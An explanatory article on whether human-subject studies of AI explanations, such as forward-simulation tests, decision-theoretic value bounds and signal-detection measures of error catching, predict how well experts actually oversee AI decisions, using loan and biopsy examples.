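# Do Tests of AI Explanations Predict Better Decisions? Validating Human-Subject Studies Against Real Outcomes

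## What explanation studies measure and what oversight requires

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field of computer science, try to give people usable information about why an AI system produced a given output. Most of these systems are neural networks, which compute an output from so many learned numbers that nobody can follow the arithmetic by inspection. An explanation is whatever a person receives about the reasons for that output, such as a list of the features that most influenced it, a few similar cases, a rule, or a paragraph of prose. Developers use explanations to debug models, and scientists use them to look for patterns in data. Hospitals, banks and courts hope that a doctor or loan officer who reads an explanation will catch the system's mistakes, which is a more demanding goal.

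Researchers seldom test directly whether explanations improve decisions. More often they ask people to predict what the system will do, or to rate how well they understand it, because such studies are cheaper to run and easier to score. It is harder to establish whether good results in these studies carry over to the decisions of working experts.

### From a prediction score to a caught error

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how much explanations help people predict a model's output. They trained a neural network to classify people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. Undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics studied examples of the network's output and predicted its output on new records, then reviewed the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In a second version, they predicted how editing a record would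 change the output. Across both versions, the students' accuracy was 70.74% before they saw explanations. Explanations from LIME, a method that lists the most influential features, raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points.

Suppose a bank has a credit model and loan officers who review the model's recommendations. The bank wants to know whether showing the officers LIME explanations would help them catch more bad recommendations.

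The starting number is somewhat uncertain. Hase and Bansal tested ten combinations of explanation method and dataset with 32 students, and only LIME on the income data passed the conventional 5% significance threshold. If all ten explanations were useless and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass about 40% of the time.

Even if a larger study confirmed the gain, the bank would still have to infer that loan officers would benefit as students did, although officers know a great deal about credit and perhaps little about regression weights. It would also have to infer that someone who can predict the model can tell when the model is wrong, which is a different kind of task. A loan officer does not need to predict the recommendation, because it is already on her screen. She needs to judge whether it suits this applicant. Hase and Bansal balanced their test records between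 cases that the network got right and cases that it got wrong, so that students could not raise their scores by guessing the true answer. This is a sound way to measure knowledge of the model, but it also removes from the score the knowledge of the applicant that the officer's judgment depends on.

The officer then has to act on her doubt, even though other files are waiting and the recommendation is usually right. The benefit also has to carry over from an experiment to the bank's own model, staff and customers. Any of these inferences can fail even when the earlier ones hold. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that results on a prediction task did not predict results on actual decisions.

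### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The parts might be income and debts on a loan application, or pixels on an X-ray, where the scores appear as a heat map. LIME computes its scores by making many altered copies of the input, recording the model's output on each, and fitting a weighted sum to the results. Its weights therefore describe the model's behavior only for inputs close to the original. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 70.6% reported using feature attribution, with 16 different techniques among them.

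An explanation by example shows similar cases beside the one at hand. Buçinca and colleagues displayed four other plates under a photograph of a meal. A simulated AI treated these plates as similar to the meal, and participants had to work out what they had in common. Some models classify by making such comparisons. A prototype model, for example, assigns an input to the class of the stored case it most resembles.

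Rules state the conditions under which an output holds. A decision tree lays out these conditions as a branching chart, while a method named Anchor searches for a short list of conditions that almost guarantee the same output wherever they apply. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 participants rules, weights or a mixture. They found that weights helped more with a model of wine quality, where the attributes had a roughly linear effect, and rules helped more with a model of mushroom edibility, where they did not.

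Language models can explain an answer in writing, either by setting out steps before it (a chain of thought) or by justifying it afterwards. These written explanations are the easiest kind to read and perhaps the easiest to overrate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) cites growing evidence that they do not always accurately describe the process that produced the answer.

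### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the standard way to sort tests of explanations into three levels, based on the people and the task involved.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal property, such as the number of features in an explanation or the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for explanation quality, and involves no human subjects. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this approach most appropriate for kinds of models already validated in experiments with people, but they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where an experiment would be unethical.

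In human-grounded evaluation, real people do a simplified task. Because laypeople can take part, researchers can recruit more participants at lower cost. They can also control conditions that they couldn't control in a workplace, such as how much time people have. Hase and Bansal's study is an example.

Application-grounded evaluation uses the real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether they find more errors or reach better diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed experts to work on a shortened or partial version of the task. Their baseline was how much an explanation written by another human would help.

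They did not assume that a result at one level would hold at the next. They listed as an open problem which factors a simpler task must keep to preserve the essence of the real one. One approach they proposed was to build a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and measured performance in each cell, then use statistical methods to identify the features that make tasks alike. Each cell would require an experiment in a real application, which they acknowledged would be expensive. Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues describe the levels as still siloed, with researchers improving computed scores and never checking them against any practical use.

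### Four families of measure

Researchers can score different things in studies at the same level. Buçinca and colleagues ran experiments in which a simulated AI assessed the fat content of meals, and their questions give examples of the three families of measures that involve people.

| Family | Sample question | What the answer is scored against |
|---|---|---|
| Computed metric | How far does the model's score fall without the highlighted features? | The model's own behavior |
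| Self-report | Do you agree that "I understand how the AI made this recommendation"? | Nothing outside the person |
| Simulation task | "What will the AI decide?" | The AI's output |
| Decision outcome | Is more than the stated share of this plate fat? | The truth about the plate |

Computed metrics are often meant to measure faithfulness, also called correctness, which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more correct explanations improve people's understanding. They generated artificial curves in which they knew exactly which stretch determined the class, and laid heat maps over the curves that overlapped that stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55%. Two hundred participants then predicted the classifications, with chance at 50%. Mean accuracy was 69% with fully correct heat maps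 and 62.5% at the 85% level, but the results were too uncertain to show whether these two levels really differed. Accuracy fell to 54.4% at the 70% level, and reducing correctness further to 55% made no meaningful difference. In this task, a developer could therefore raise an explanation's correctness from 55 to 70% without helping users predict the classifications.

Self-reports are the easiest measure to collect, but they can change when the other measures don't. In Hong and Roth's study, 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would answer follow-up questions. When they saw the model's written reasons, their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each phase, a gain in accuracy that small could be due to chance.

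Simulation tasks come in two forms. In forward simulation, a person predicts the AI's output from the input and the explanation. The second form, counterfactual simulation, has changed in meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim had people say what must change in the input to obtain a different output, and Rawshan and colleagues still run it that way. Hase and Bansal instead supplied the edited input and asked for the new output, which is easier to do at scale. Recent work such as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses Hase and Bansal's definition.

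A decision outcome is the quality of the person's own decision, judged by the truth and by the cost of each kind of error. The comparison matters as much as the score. In the food study, people who worked without any AI answered 46% of questions correctly, people who saw a recommendation 68%, and people who saw a recommendation with an explanation 74%. The incremental effect of the explanation is therefore 6 points. Anyone who compared the last group with the first would credit the explanation with 28. (Only 19 people saw a recommendation alone, so even the 6 points are a rough figure.)

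### Oversight as noticing, judging and acting

Oversight means that a person notices when an AI output may be wrong or harmful, judges whether it is, and then corrects it, stops it or passes it to someone with more authority. The person can fail at each of these steps separately.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked participants to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model priced a few apartments with unusual layouts, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high. People who could see the model's internal weights corrected these mistakes less than people who could not. When the researchers added a line of text pointing out the unusual layouts, the difference essentially disappeared. Seeing the weights had most likely drawn people's attention away from the apartments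 themselves.

Judging a system's recommendation requires knowledge that the system lacks. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem leaves something out. One of their examples is a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but does not consider whether patients will stick to the treatment. A physician who sees which factors went into a recommendation may spot that gap, but only if she already knows that adherence matters. A test in which students predict the system's output would not measure that knowledge.

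Whether someone can act on an explanation depends on their job as well as on the person. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that explanations meant for oversight should connect to the judgments or actions they are supposed to enable, and 38.2% of the people they surveyed named integration into workflows as a difficulty. They also note that a domain expert may want to impose a safety constraint on a model but lack the authority to retrain it. More intervention is not always better. A loan officer who overrides every recommendation will reject all the model's correct answers along with its errors, so a measure of decision outcomes has to include both.

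### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

The best-known count of how many explainable AI papers test their explanations on people comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, of which 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. They read those 253 and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested an explanation on people in some form and 109 had not. The 128 make up 54% of the 237 papers (the paper gives 56% in one place, apparently by mistake) and 0.70% of all 18,254.

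That 0.70% is better treated as a lower bound. The filter searched for "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study". Other counts are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found user studies in 11% of the papers, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. When they checked 25 of the model's answers by hand, they agreed with 88% of them. Nauta and colleagues (2023), whom Suh and colleagues cite, found evaluation with users in one in five of the 300 papers they sampled. The true share depends on which papers should be counted, but in all three counts most papers reported no evaluation with users.

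Not all of the 128 studies bear on oversight. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to test tools meant for pilots or doctors, some had only two or three experts, and many simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable. Suh and colleagues did not separate experts from students, so the number of studies that measured working experts' decisions is unknown, but it must be smaller than 128.

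To justify a claim about oversight from a prediction score, a bank or hospital would first work out which errors its experts could catch in the decision at hand and how much any explanation could add. Then it would run the prediction test and check what the scores and questionnaires measure. Next it would compare prediction and decision results on the same task and measure the decisions of working experts. With enough of these comparisons, it could test whether prediction scores can replace decision outcomes, which are harder to measure. It would still need to show that the result holds for the deployed system, and if that system is a language model, the auditors may not know the right answer themselves. Finally, it would decide what to certify. Psychometricians use a validity argument for this, which sets out each inference from a test score to its use and the evidence for that inference.

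## Defining the oversight decision and the most an explanation could add

A hospital that wants to know whether an explanation helps its doctors must start with the decision they make, because an explanation that suits one job may be useless for another. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that an engineer debugging a model may need a faithful account of it, while someone acting on its advice needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. To test whether an explanation meets this second need, they suggest asking people to judge whether a particular output is uncertain.

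In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer a way to set up the problem mathematically. They treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it could improve, or does improve, the recipient's decisions.

### Writing down the decision

They describe a decision by first listing the actions open to the person and the possible states of the world. She doesn't know which state is the true one. They then give a score for each action in each state, and the probability of each state before she looks at the case. Finally, they list what she sees before she acts: the features of the case, the AI's prediction and perhaps an explanation.

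In their main example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping it scores ε, a fixed number between 0 and 1, whether or not the patient has the disease, because nobody finds out without a biopsy.

The choice of ε reflects how bad a missed disease is relative to a needless biopsy. If the patient has the disease with probability p, a biopsy has an expected score of p and no biopsy scores ε, so the physician should order one whenever p is greater than ε. Compared with the best choice, missing the disease loses 1 − ε and a needless biopsy loses ε. Guo and colleagues set ε at 0.5 for demonstration, which treats the two errors as equally bad. A hospital that considers a missed disease four times as bad as a needless biopsy would set ε at 0.2, and its physicians would order a biopsy for anyone with more than a 20% chance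 of having the disease.

Doctors may not agree on one number, and they may weigh a missed diagnosis differently for a young patient than for an old one. In such cases, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for every threshold at which a person might switch from one action to the other, and reporting the lowest value.

### How much anyone could gain

To find the most that information could be worth, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how often each piece of evidence goes with each state, and who always takes the action with the highest expected score. Call her average score R(V) when she sees the evidence V:

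R(V) = average over v of [ the highest expected score of any action, given v ]

R(∅) is her score when she sees no evidence about the individual case and has to treat all cases alike.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease and ε is 0.5. Ordering a biopsy for everyone scores 0.4 and ordering none scores 0.5, so R(∅) is 0.5. Now suppose an X-ray sorts the patients into two equal groups, with disease rates of 70% and 10%. The ideal reasoner orders biopsies only for the first group and averages 0.6, so the X-ray is worth 0.1.

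Guo and colleagues define three values in this way. In the formulas below, X is the features of the case and A is the decisions people make without the explanation. B is the average score of real people who have the explanation, and B₀ is their average score without it.

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) | The most anyone could gain by telling cases apart |
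| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(A) | The part of the available information that people's decisions do not yet reflect |
| Behavioral value | B − B₀ | The change in real people's scores when they get the explanation |

The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a developer can check whether a problem leaves room for improvement before building anything. If the ideal reasoner gains little from seeing the individual case, no explanation of that case can be expected to help much.

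R(A) is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees people's decisions but not the case. It is a generous measure of what people already know. If a doctor orders far too many biopsies, the ideal reasoner can allow for that habit even though the doctor does not, so R(A) is at least as high as the doctor's own score, B₀. An explanation that corrects the habit could therefore have a behavioral value larger than the human-complementary value without telling the doctor anything new about her patients.

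Measuring the behavioral value requires an experiment that assigns explanations at random. The value can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by ignoring the cases and following the base rate. Guo and colleagues regard that as a sign of a badly designed task, since simply telling people the base rate could have helped.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

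Under this framework, an explanation that a program computes from the features and the prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has both.

The proof is short. Given the features x and the prediction ŷ, the program always returns the same explanation z. That explanation was therefore certain to appear whether or not the patient has the disease. Evidence that is equally likely either way cannot change a probability, so by Bayes' rule

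p(disease | x, ŷ, z) = p(disease | x, ŷ).

If the probabilities are the same, the ideal reasoner takes the same action and earns the same score. Guo and colleagues derive this result from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that a signal computed from another signal can never be more useful than the original. By the same argument, the AI's prediction does not help an ideal reasoner who has all the information the model used.

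A real radiologist has the whole X-ray in front of her but cannot turn millions of pixels into an exact probability of disease. Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation might help her. If she perceives the evidence imprecisely, the explanation may be easier to use than the image. If she reads the evidence correctly but chooses badly, perhaps for lack of time, she could judge whether the prediction is right by comparing the features the explanation highlights with the ones she would have expected.

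In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) tested explanations that made the AI's mistakes especially easy to spot. People followed wrong advice less often when they had these explanations than when they had less conspicuous ones. An ideal reasoner would have needed neither kind. (The comparison is exploratory, with only 15 people in the group that saw the most conspicuous explanations.)

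People also need some idea of how symptoms or predictions relate to the disease to judge a prediction or its explanation. According to Guo and colleagues, an explanation could help someone without this knowledge only by giving direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is correct.

The proof covers only explanations computed from the case and the prediction. If a system also retrieved an old test result that the doctor had not seen, it would give her new evidence, and even an ideal reasoner could gain from that.

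### Estimates from X-rays and online reviews

Guo and colleagues applied the biopsy example to hospital records and chest X-rays, with cardiac dysfunction as the disease and blood tests to determine who had it. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline R(∅), which leaves a fair amount of room for improvement.

They then asked how much of this value an ideal reasoner could get from an explanation without the X-ray. A similar case was worth more than a list of important features from LIME or SHAP, another attribution method. But every kind of explanation was worth far less than the X-ray, so a doctor would still have to get most of the useful information from the image.

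The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, but Guo and colleagues estimated it without decisions from doctors. They generated the "human" decisions by applying a rule to findings in radiology reports. These decisions reflected almost none of the usable information, because the human-complementary value was about as large as the whole theoretic value. The rule may explain this result, and radiologists' own decisions might reflect more of the information.

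Their re-analysis of two earlier experiments used real human decisions. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to identify fake hotel reviews. Each condition had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews. Without help, workers were right about 51% of the time, close to chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

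In the hotel experiment, showing people a heat map of the ten most heavily weighted words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13) compared with showing the AI's prediction alone, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the beer and book experiments, every effect was between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue that their framework would have predicted this failure, because most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions already reflected.

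In the hotel study, a heat map that highlighted ten random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points, and its confidence interval overlaps heavily with that of the real heat map. Most of the gain may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted, which weakens the result as support for explanations. Lai and Tan found that adding explanations to the prediction had much the same effect as telling workers how accurate the AI was. Perhaps any display that made the AI look competent led workers to follow it more, which would have raised their accuracy because they were nearly guessing on their own and the AI was right 87% of the time.

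In Bansal and colleagues' study, where that advantage was absent, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy tended to rise when the AI was right and fall when it was wrong, with little net change.

### What the ceiling leaves out

R(X) is hard to estimate when the features are images or text. No two X-rays are identical, so each one appears in the data with a single known outcome. An ideal reasoner who learned from these data would memorize the outcomes and appear to make perfect decisions.

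To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and estimate how common the disease is in each group. They make the estimates on half of the data and keep a grouping only if the score is not noticeably lower on the other half. But grouping discards detail that a radiologist may see, so she could in principle score above the supposed ceiling. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and say experiments should show people the grouped cases too. That would not help a hospital much, because its doctors will be reading individual X-rays.

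The estimates can also look too high. In the hotel experiment, Guo and colleagues report that people's decisions without explanations had a value of about 0.1, or about 20% of the theoretic value. These rounded figures imply a theoretic value near 0.5. Since guessing scores 0.5, the ideal reasoner would have to classify almost every review correctly, far better than the AI's 87%. The text may contain that much information, but an error in the estimate is at least as plausible.

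The ceiling also has to account for what an expert knows and the AI does not. For example, a doctor may know that a patient is short of breath when the model receives only the X-ray. Guo and colleagues check for such private information by comparing an ideal reasoner who sees the model's input with one who also sees the expert's decisions. If the decisions improve the reasoner's score, the expert knew something extra, and the higher score becomes the new ceiling. The check can miss private information because a yes-or-no decision conveys little of what a doctor knows.

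Fok and Weld have argued that an explanation can improve people's decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues cite this argument but disagree. A warning that the AI is unreliable for a certain kind of patient doesn't let a doctor verify the AI's answer for the patient at hand, but it may lead her to rely more on private information, such as what she can see for herself.

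### Scoring oversight as error detection

The same framework fits oversight if the unknown state is whether the AI's output is wrong and the actions are to accept or override it. It also fits researchers who inspect a model's internal workings for signs of bad training. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) considers human oversight effective only if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors. They propose studying error detection with signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people judge noisy evidence.

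The hit rate, H, is the share of AI errors that the expert catches, and the false-override rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that she rejects.

Suppose an expert reviews 1,000 cases, and the AI gets 50 of them wrong. She corrects every error she catches.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 20 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 30 of 950 | 50 of 950 |
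| Wrong final decisions | 60 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| Bias (c) | 1.06 | 0.81 |

The explanation makes decisions less accurate, raising the number of wrong ones from 60 to 75. But suppose a missed error does k times as much harm as a wrong override. The total harm is then 30k + 30 without the explanation and 25k + 50 with it. The explanation prevents five missed errors but adds 20 wrong overrides, so it is worth having if k is greater than 4. That could well be true if a missed error is a missed cancer and a wrong override is an unnecessary second scan. In other work the harm varies from case to case, as in fraud review, where analysts can weight each error by the money at stake.

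The biopsy rule gives the same answer. The explanation led to 25 more overrides, and five of them (20%) were right. If a missed error is four times as bad as a wrong override, the expert should override whenever the chance of an error is above 20%, just as the doctor should order a biopsy when ε is 0.2.

The AI on its own would be 95% accurate, better than the expert with or without the explanation. A hospital that cared only about accuracy would therefore do best to remove the expert. She is worth keeping (leaving aside her salary) once a missed error is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrong override. When that ratio is between 1.5 and 4, she does best without the explanation.

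Costs show whether the explanation is worth having, but not how it changed the expert's judgment. Signal detection theory separates her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, called sensitivity, from her general readiness to override, called response bias. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means the expert wants stronger evidence before she overrides.

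In the example, d′ barely changes, while c falls from 1.06 to 0.81. The explanation made the expert more willing to override but hardly any better at telling which outputs are wrong. The hospital might get the same benefit by telling her to override more readily, which would cost much less than building an explanation system. If d′ had risen substantially, such an instruction could not have replaced the explanation.

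Experiments suggest that such shifts in bias are common. Benk and Miller gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present. People who saw an AI recommendation, with or without an explanation, needed less evidence to say yes than people who worked alone, but sensitivity and accuracy did not differ significantly. A hit meant finding a theme rather than an AI error. Each person did only ten puzzles in the test phase, so the study could easily have missed a modest change in sensitivity.

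Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined 16 kinds of explanation in four datasets, including the hotel, beer and book reviews. They found no clear overall pattern of explanations helping people tell right advice from wrong, or consistently shifting their bias toward accepting or rejecting it. For the hotel reviews, they calculated that people could have done much better by following the AI more often. AI overseers can instead become more likely to reject correct answers. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave language models more detailed accounts of another model's work, the overseers still caught nearly every error, but one went from rejecting 58% of correct answers to rejecting 96%.

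Measuring these effects takes many cases because only the AI's errors count toward the hit rate. In the invented example, the rise from 20 to 25 errors caught is only about one standard error if the two conditions use separate cases, so it could easily be due to chance. To detect a rise from 40% to 50% with the usual 80% power, a study would need about 390 AI errors in each condition. At an error rate of 5%, that means nearly 8,000 cases per condition, each reviewed by an expert. Prediction tests are much cheaper, partly because every case counts, whether the AI was right or wrong.

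## Running a forward-simulation test

In a forward-simulation test, some people study explanations and others do not, and then both groups predict the AI's outputs on new cases. If the first group is more accurate, a researcher may conclude that the explanations taught them something about the AI. Because people can often predict an AI's output without learning anything from an explanation, most of the work in designing a test goes into ruling out other reasons for accurate predictions.

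To run such a test on its credit model, the bank would have to choose the cases, train participants with feedback, hide the model's output, collect predictions on new cases, and compare the results with those of people who had the same training but no explanations.

### Choosing the cases

Testing participants on a random sample of past applications may not show whether they understand the bank's model. If the model is right 95% of the time, a participant who can tell which applicants will repay will match nearly all of its outputs without knowing anything about it.

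Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in their test so that students couldn't score well just by giving the true answer instead of predicting the network's. Their network was right about 83% of the time on the income data, so a student who always gave the true answer would have scored about 83% on a random sample but only 50% on theirs.

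Balancing does not entirely remove the effect of prior knowledge, because the same cases are often hard for both people and models. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models replaced human participants and predicted the classifier's outputs with over 70% accuracy on several balanced datasets, given only a task description and the class names. Always choosing the true answer would have scored 50%, so the language models must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

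A balanced score can also hide how well people anticipate the model's mistakes, which is what an overseer most needs to know. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 90% on applications the model gets right and leave it at 60% on those it gets wrong. The balanced score rises from 70% to 75%, even though people are no better at predicting the mistakes. The bank should therefore report the two kinds of case separately. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), heat maps helped people predict an image classifier's outputs, but participants' accuracy was only 60.7% overall, 43.8% on the classifier's false negatives and 49.2% on its false positives.

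If most cases are easy, people will predict them correctly without help, so the explanation can't improve their predictions much. The bank could first try the cases on a few people and replace the cases that almost everyone gets right. Any gain it then finds applies to hard cases, not to its whole caseload.

Errors are also hard to collect when the model is nearly always right. With a 5% error rate, the bank would have to review about 320 past loans to find 16 errors. The bank will never learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so it cannot identify the model's mistakes among them.

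### Training with feedback

People learn a lot about a model just from seeing what it does. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answers questions about photographs. They gave each of 280 online workers 100 photographs with the same question, such as what color the umbrella is. Some workers got feedback on the first 50 photographs, and nobody got any on the last 50.

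On those last 50, workers who had received feedback predicted the model's exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for those who had not. They had learned patterns in its answers, such as that it usually answered "no" when asked whether it was raining. Adding heat maps or a chart of the model's confidence made no significant difference. If the researchers had given feedback only to the workers who saw explanations, they could have credited the explanations with a 30-percentage-point gain that came entirely from the feedback.

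The researchers also asked other workers to predict whether the model would answer correctly, which is closer to what an overseer does. Feedback raised accuracy on this task by 13 points, and explanations again did not improve it significantly. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

Participants also have to remember what they learned. Hase and Bansal showed students 16 examples and did not let them look back during the test. Some students said they had trouble remembering what they had noticed. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) let participants consult the training examples while making predictions.

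### Hiding the output

The test is pointless if participants can see the AI's output, and an explanation can reveal it indirectly. The LIME display in Hase and Bansal's study included the network's predicted output. Even without that line, a reader could estimate the output by adding up the feature weights.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a program trained to do Hase and Bansal's task with the explanation of each test case in view. With LIME explanations, it predicted 94.2% of outputs correctly after 16 training examples and all of them after 100. Without explanations, it predicted 82.3% and 85.7% correctly. The program had probably learned to infer the output from LIME's weights.

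Hase and Bansal, like Colin and colleagues, kept explanations from giving away the answer by explaining only the training examples. An alternative is to estimate how much of the gain comes from explanations that do give it away. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) does this by checking whether a simulator, in this case another model, can guess the output from the explanation alone. It then calculates the gain separately for cases where the simulator can and cannot guess the output, and averages the two gains with equal weight.

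Suppose 80 of 100 explanations reveal the output and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 raise it by 2 points. The ordinary average gain is 24.4 points and the adjusted gain is 16. The 2-point gain is more informative for the bank than either average, because its officers will already see the output on their screens.

A loan officer will have an explanation of the application in front of her, but a test that hides the explanations measures only what participants remember about the model in general. An explanation that helps with one application but teaches nothing about the next would therefore fail the test.

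The bank should also require a prediction for every case. If participants can skip cases, a rule that covers a few of them perfectly will look better than an explanation that helps a little with all of them.

### Comparing with people who saw no explanation

Hase and Bansal had no such group, so they compared each student's predictions before and after the explanations, on the same test cases, and attributed any improvement to the explanations. Colin and colleagues object that the order never varied, so students may have improved simply from doing the task a second time.

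Practice seems to matter for the main result. The average gain across the ten combinations of method and dataset was about 3 points. If practice accounted for all of that, LIME's gain on the income data would fall from 11.25 to about 8 points, which is no longer clearly above zero given a margin of error of nearly 9 points. Practice may have contributed less, since scores fell for one combination, but measuring its effect would have required a group that repeated the task without explanations.

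*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* presents the 11.25-point figure as a result of forward simulation, but that figure combines forward and counterfactual tests. In the forward tests alone, with both datasets combined, LIME raised accuracy by 5.7 points with a margin of error of about 9, and no method produced a significant gain.

Colin and colleagues assigned each participant to one group and included a placebo group, which saw heat maps of visually striking areas computed without the model. The placebo tests whether a heat map helps merely by making people pay more attention. They recruited 1,150 online workers and kept about 240 for each of three image tasks, or roughly 30 per group. Participants had three rounds of training, each followed by a short test without explanations.

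In one task, a model distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background. By the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM heat maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's outputs, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations and 61.4% for those with placebo maps. Explanations also helped people predict a model that sorted leaves into two plant families, but not one that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map can highlight an animal's ears but cannot show what about the ears matters.

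The fox task resembles the bank's problem more closely than the husky task does, because people had to understand why a generally accurate model failed on similar-looking cases. In the husky task, they only had to notice one crude shortcut.

### Predicting the output for an edited case

In a counterfactual version of the bank's test, an officer might see that the model rejected an applicant and why, then predict whether it would still reject him if his debts were halved.

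The explanation can stay on the screen because it concerns the original case and usually does not reveal the new output. Participants then do not have to memorize it. Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that half of them changed the output and students could not score well by always answering "no change".

Their prototype model explains an output by showing the most similar stored case. These explanations raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests (margin of error about 8.6) but lowered it by 2.6 points in forward tests, well within the margin of error. They suggest that these explanations may help only when people see them next to the case. A forward test with the explanations hidden would not have shown that benefit.

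Counterfactual simulation is the better choice when an explanation is meant to clarify a single decision, or when the overseer needs to know how much a doubtful fact matters. For example, an officer who suspects that an applicant's file lists the wrong income wants to know whether correcting it would change the recommendation. Forward simulation suits explanations meant to teach people how the model behaves in general. Tests of language models' written explanations, such as those in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, often use the counterfactual form.

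Hase and Bansal generated their edits automatically, and many of the edited movie reviews contained wording that no reviewer would use. They still considered these cases worthwhile because the network has to respond to strange inputs too. A bank would learn more from changes that occur in its files, such as a corrected income or a newly discovered debt.

An edit can also make an explanation irrelevant. For one review, the Anchor method gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive classification. The edit replaced that word, so the rule no longer applied and couldn't help students predict the new output.

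### How correct an explanation has to be

Baer and colleagues used forward simulation to test how inaccurate an explanation of a model can be before people stop learning from it. Each of their artificial curves fluctuated randomly and contained an added peak or valley covering 15% of its length. A peak meant class A and a valley meant class B. The random peaks and valleys were about as large, so participants needed the heat map to find the added one. The heat map showed where to look without revealing the class, so it could stay on the screen during the test.

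Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback and then 20 test trials without it. The researchers made the heat maps less correct by shifting them sideways. In the 70% group, for example, 30% of the highlighted area fell on an irrelevant part of the curve.

| Correctness of heat map | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
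| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

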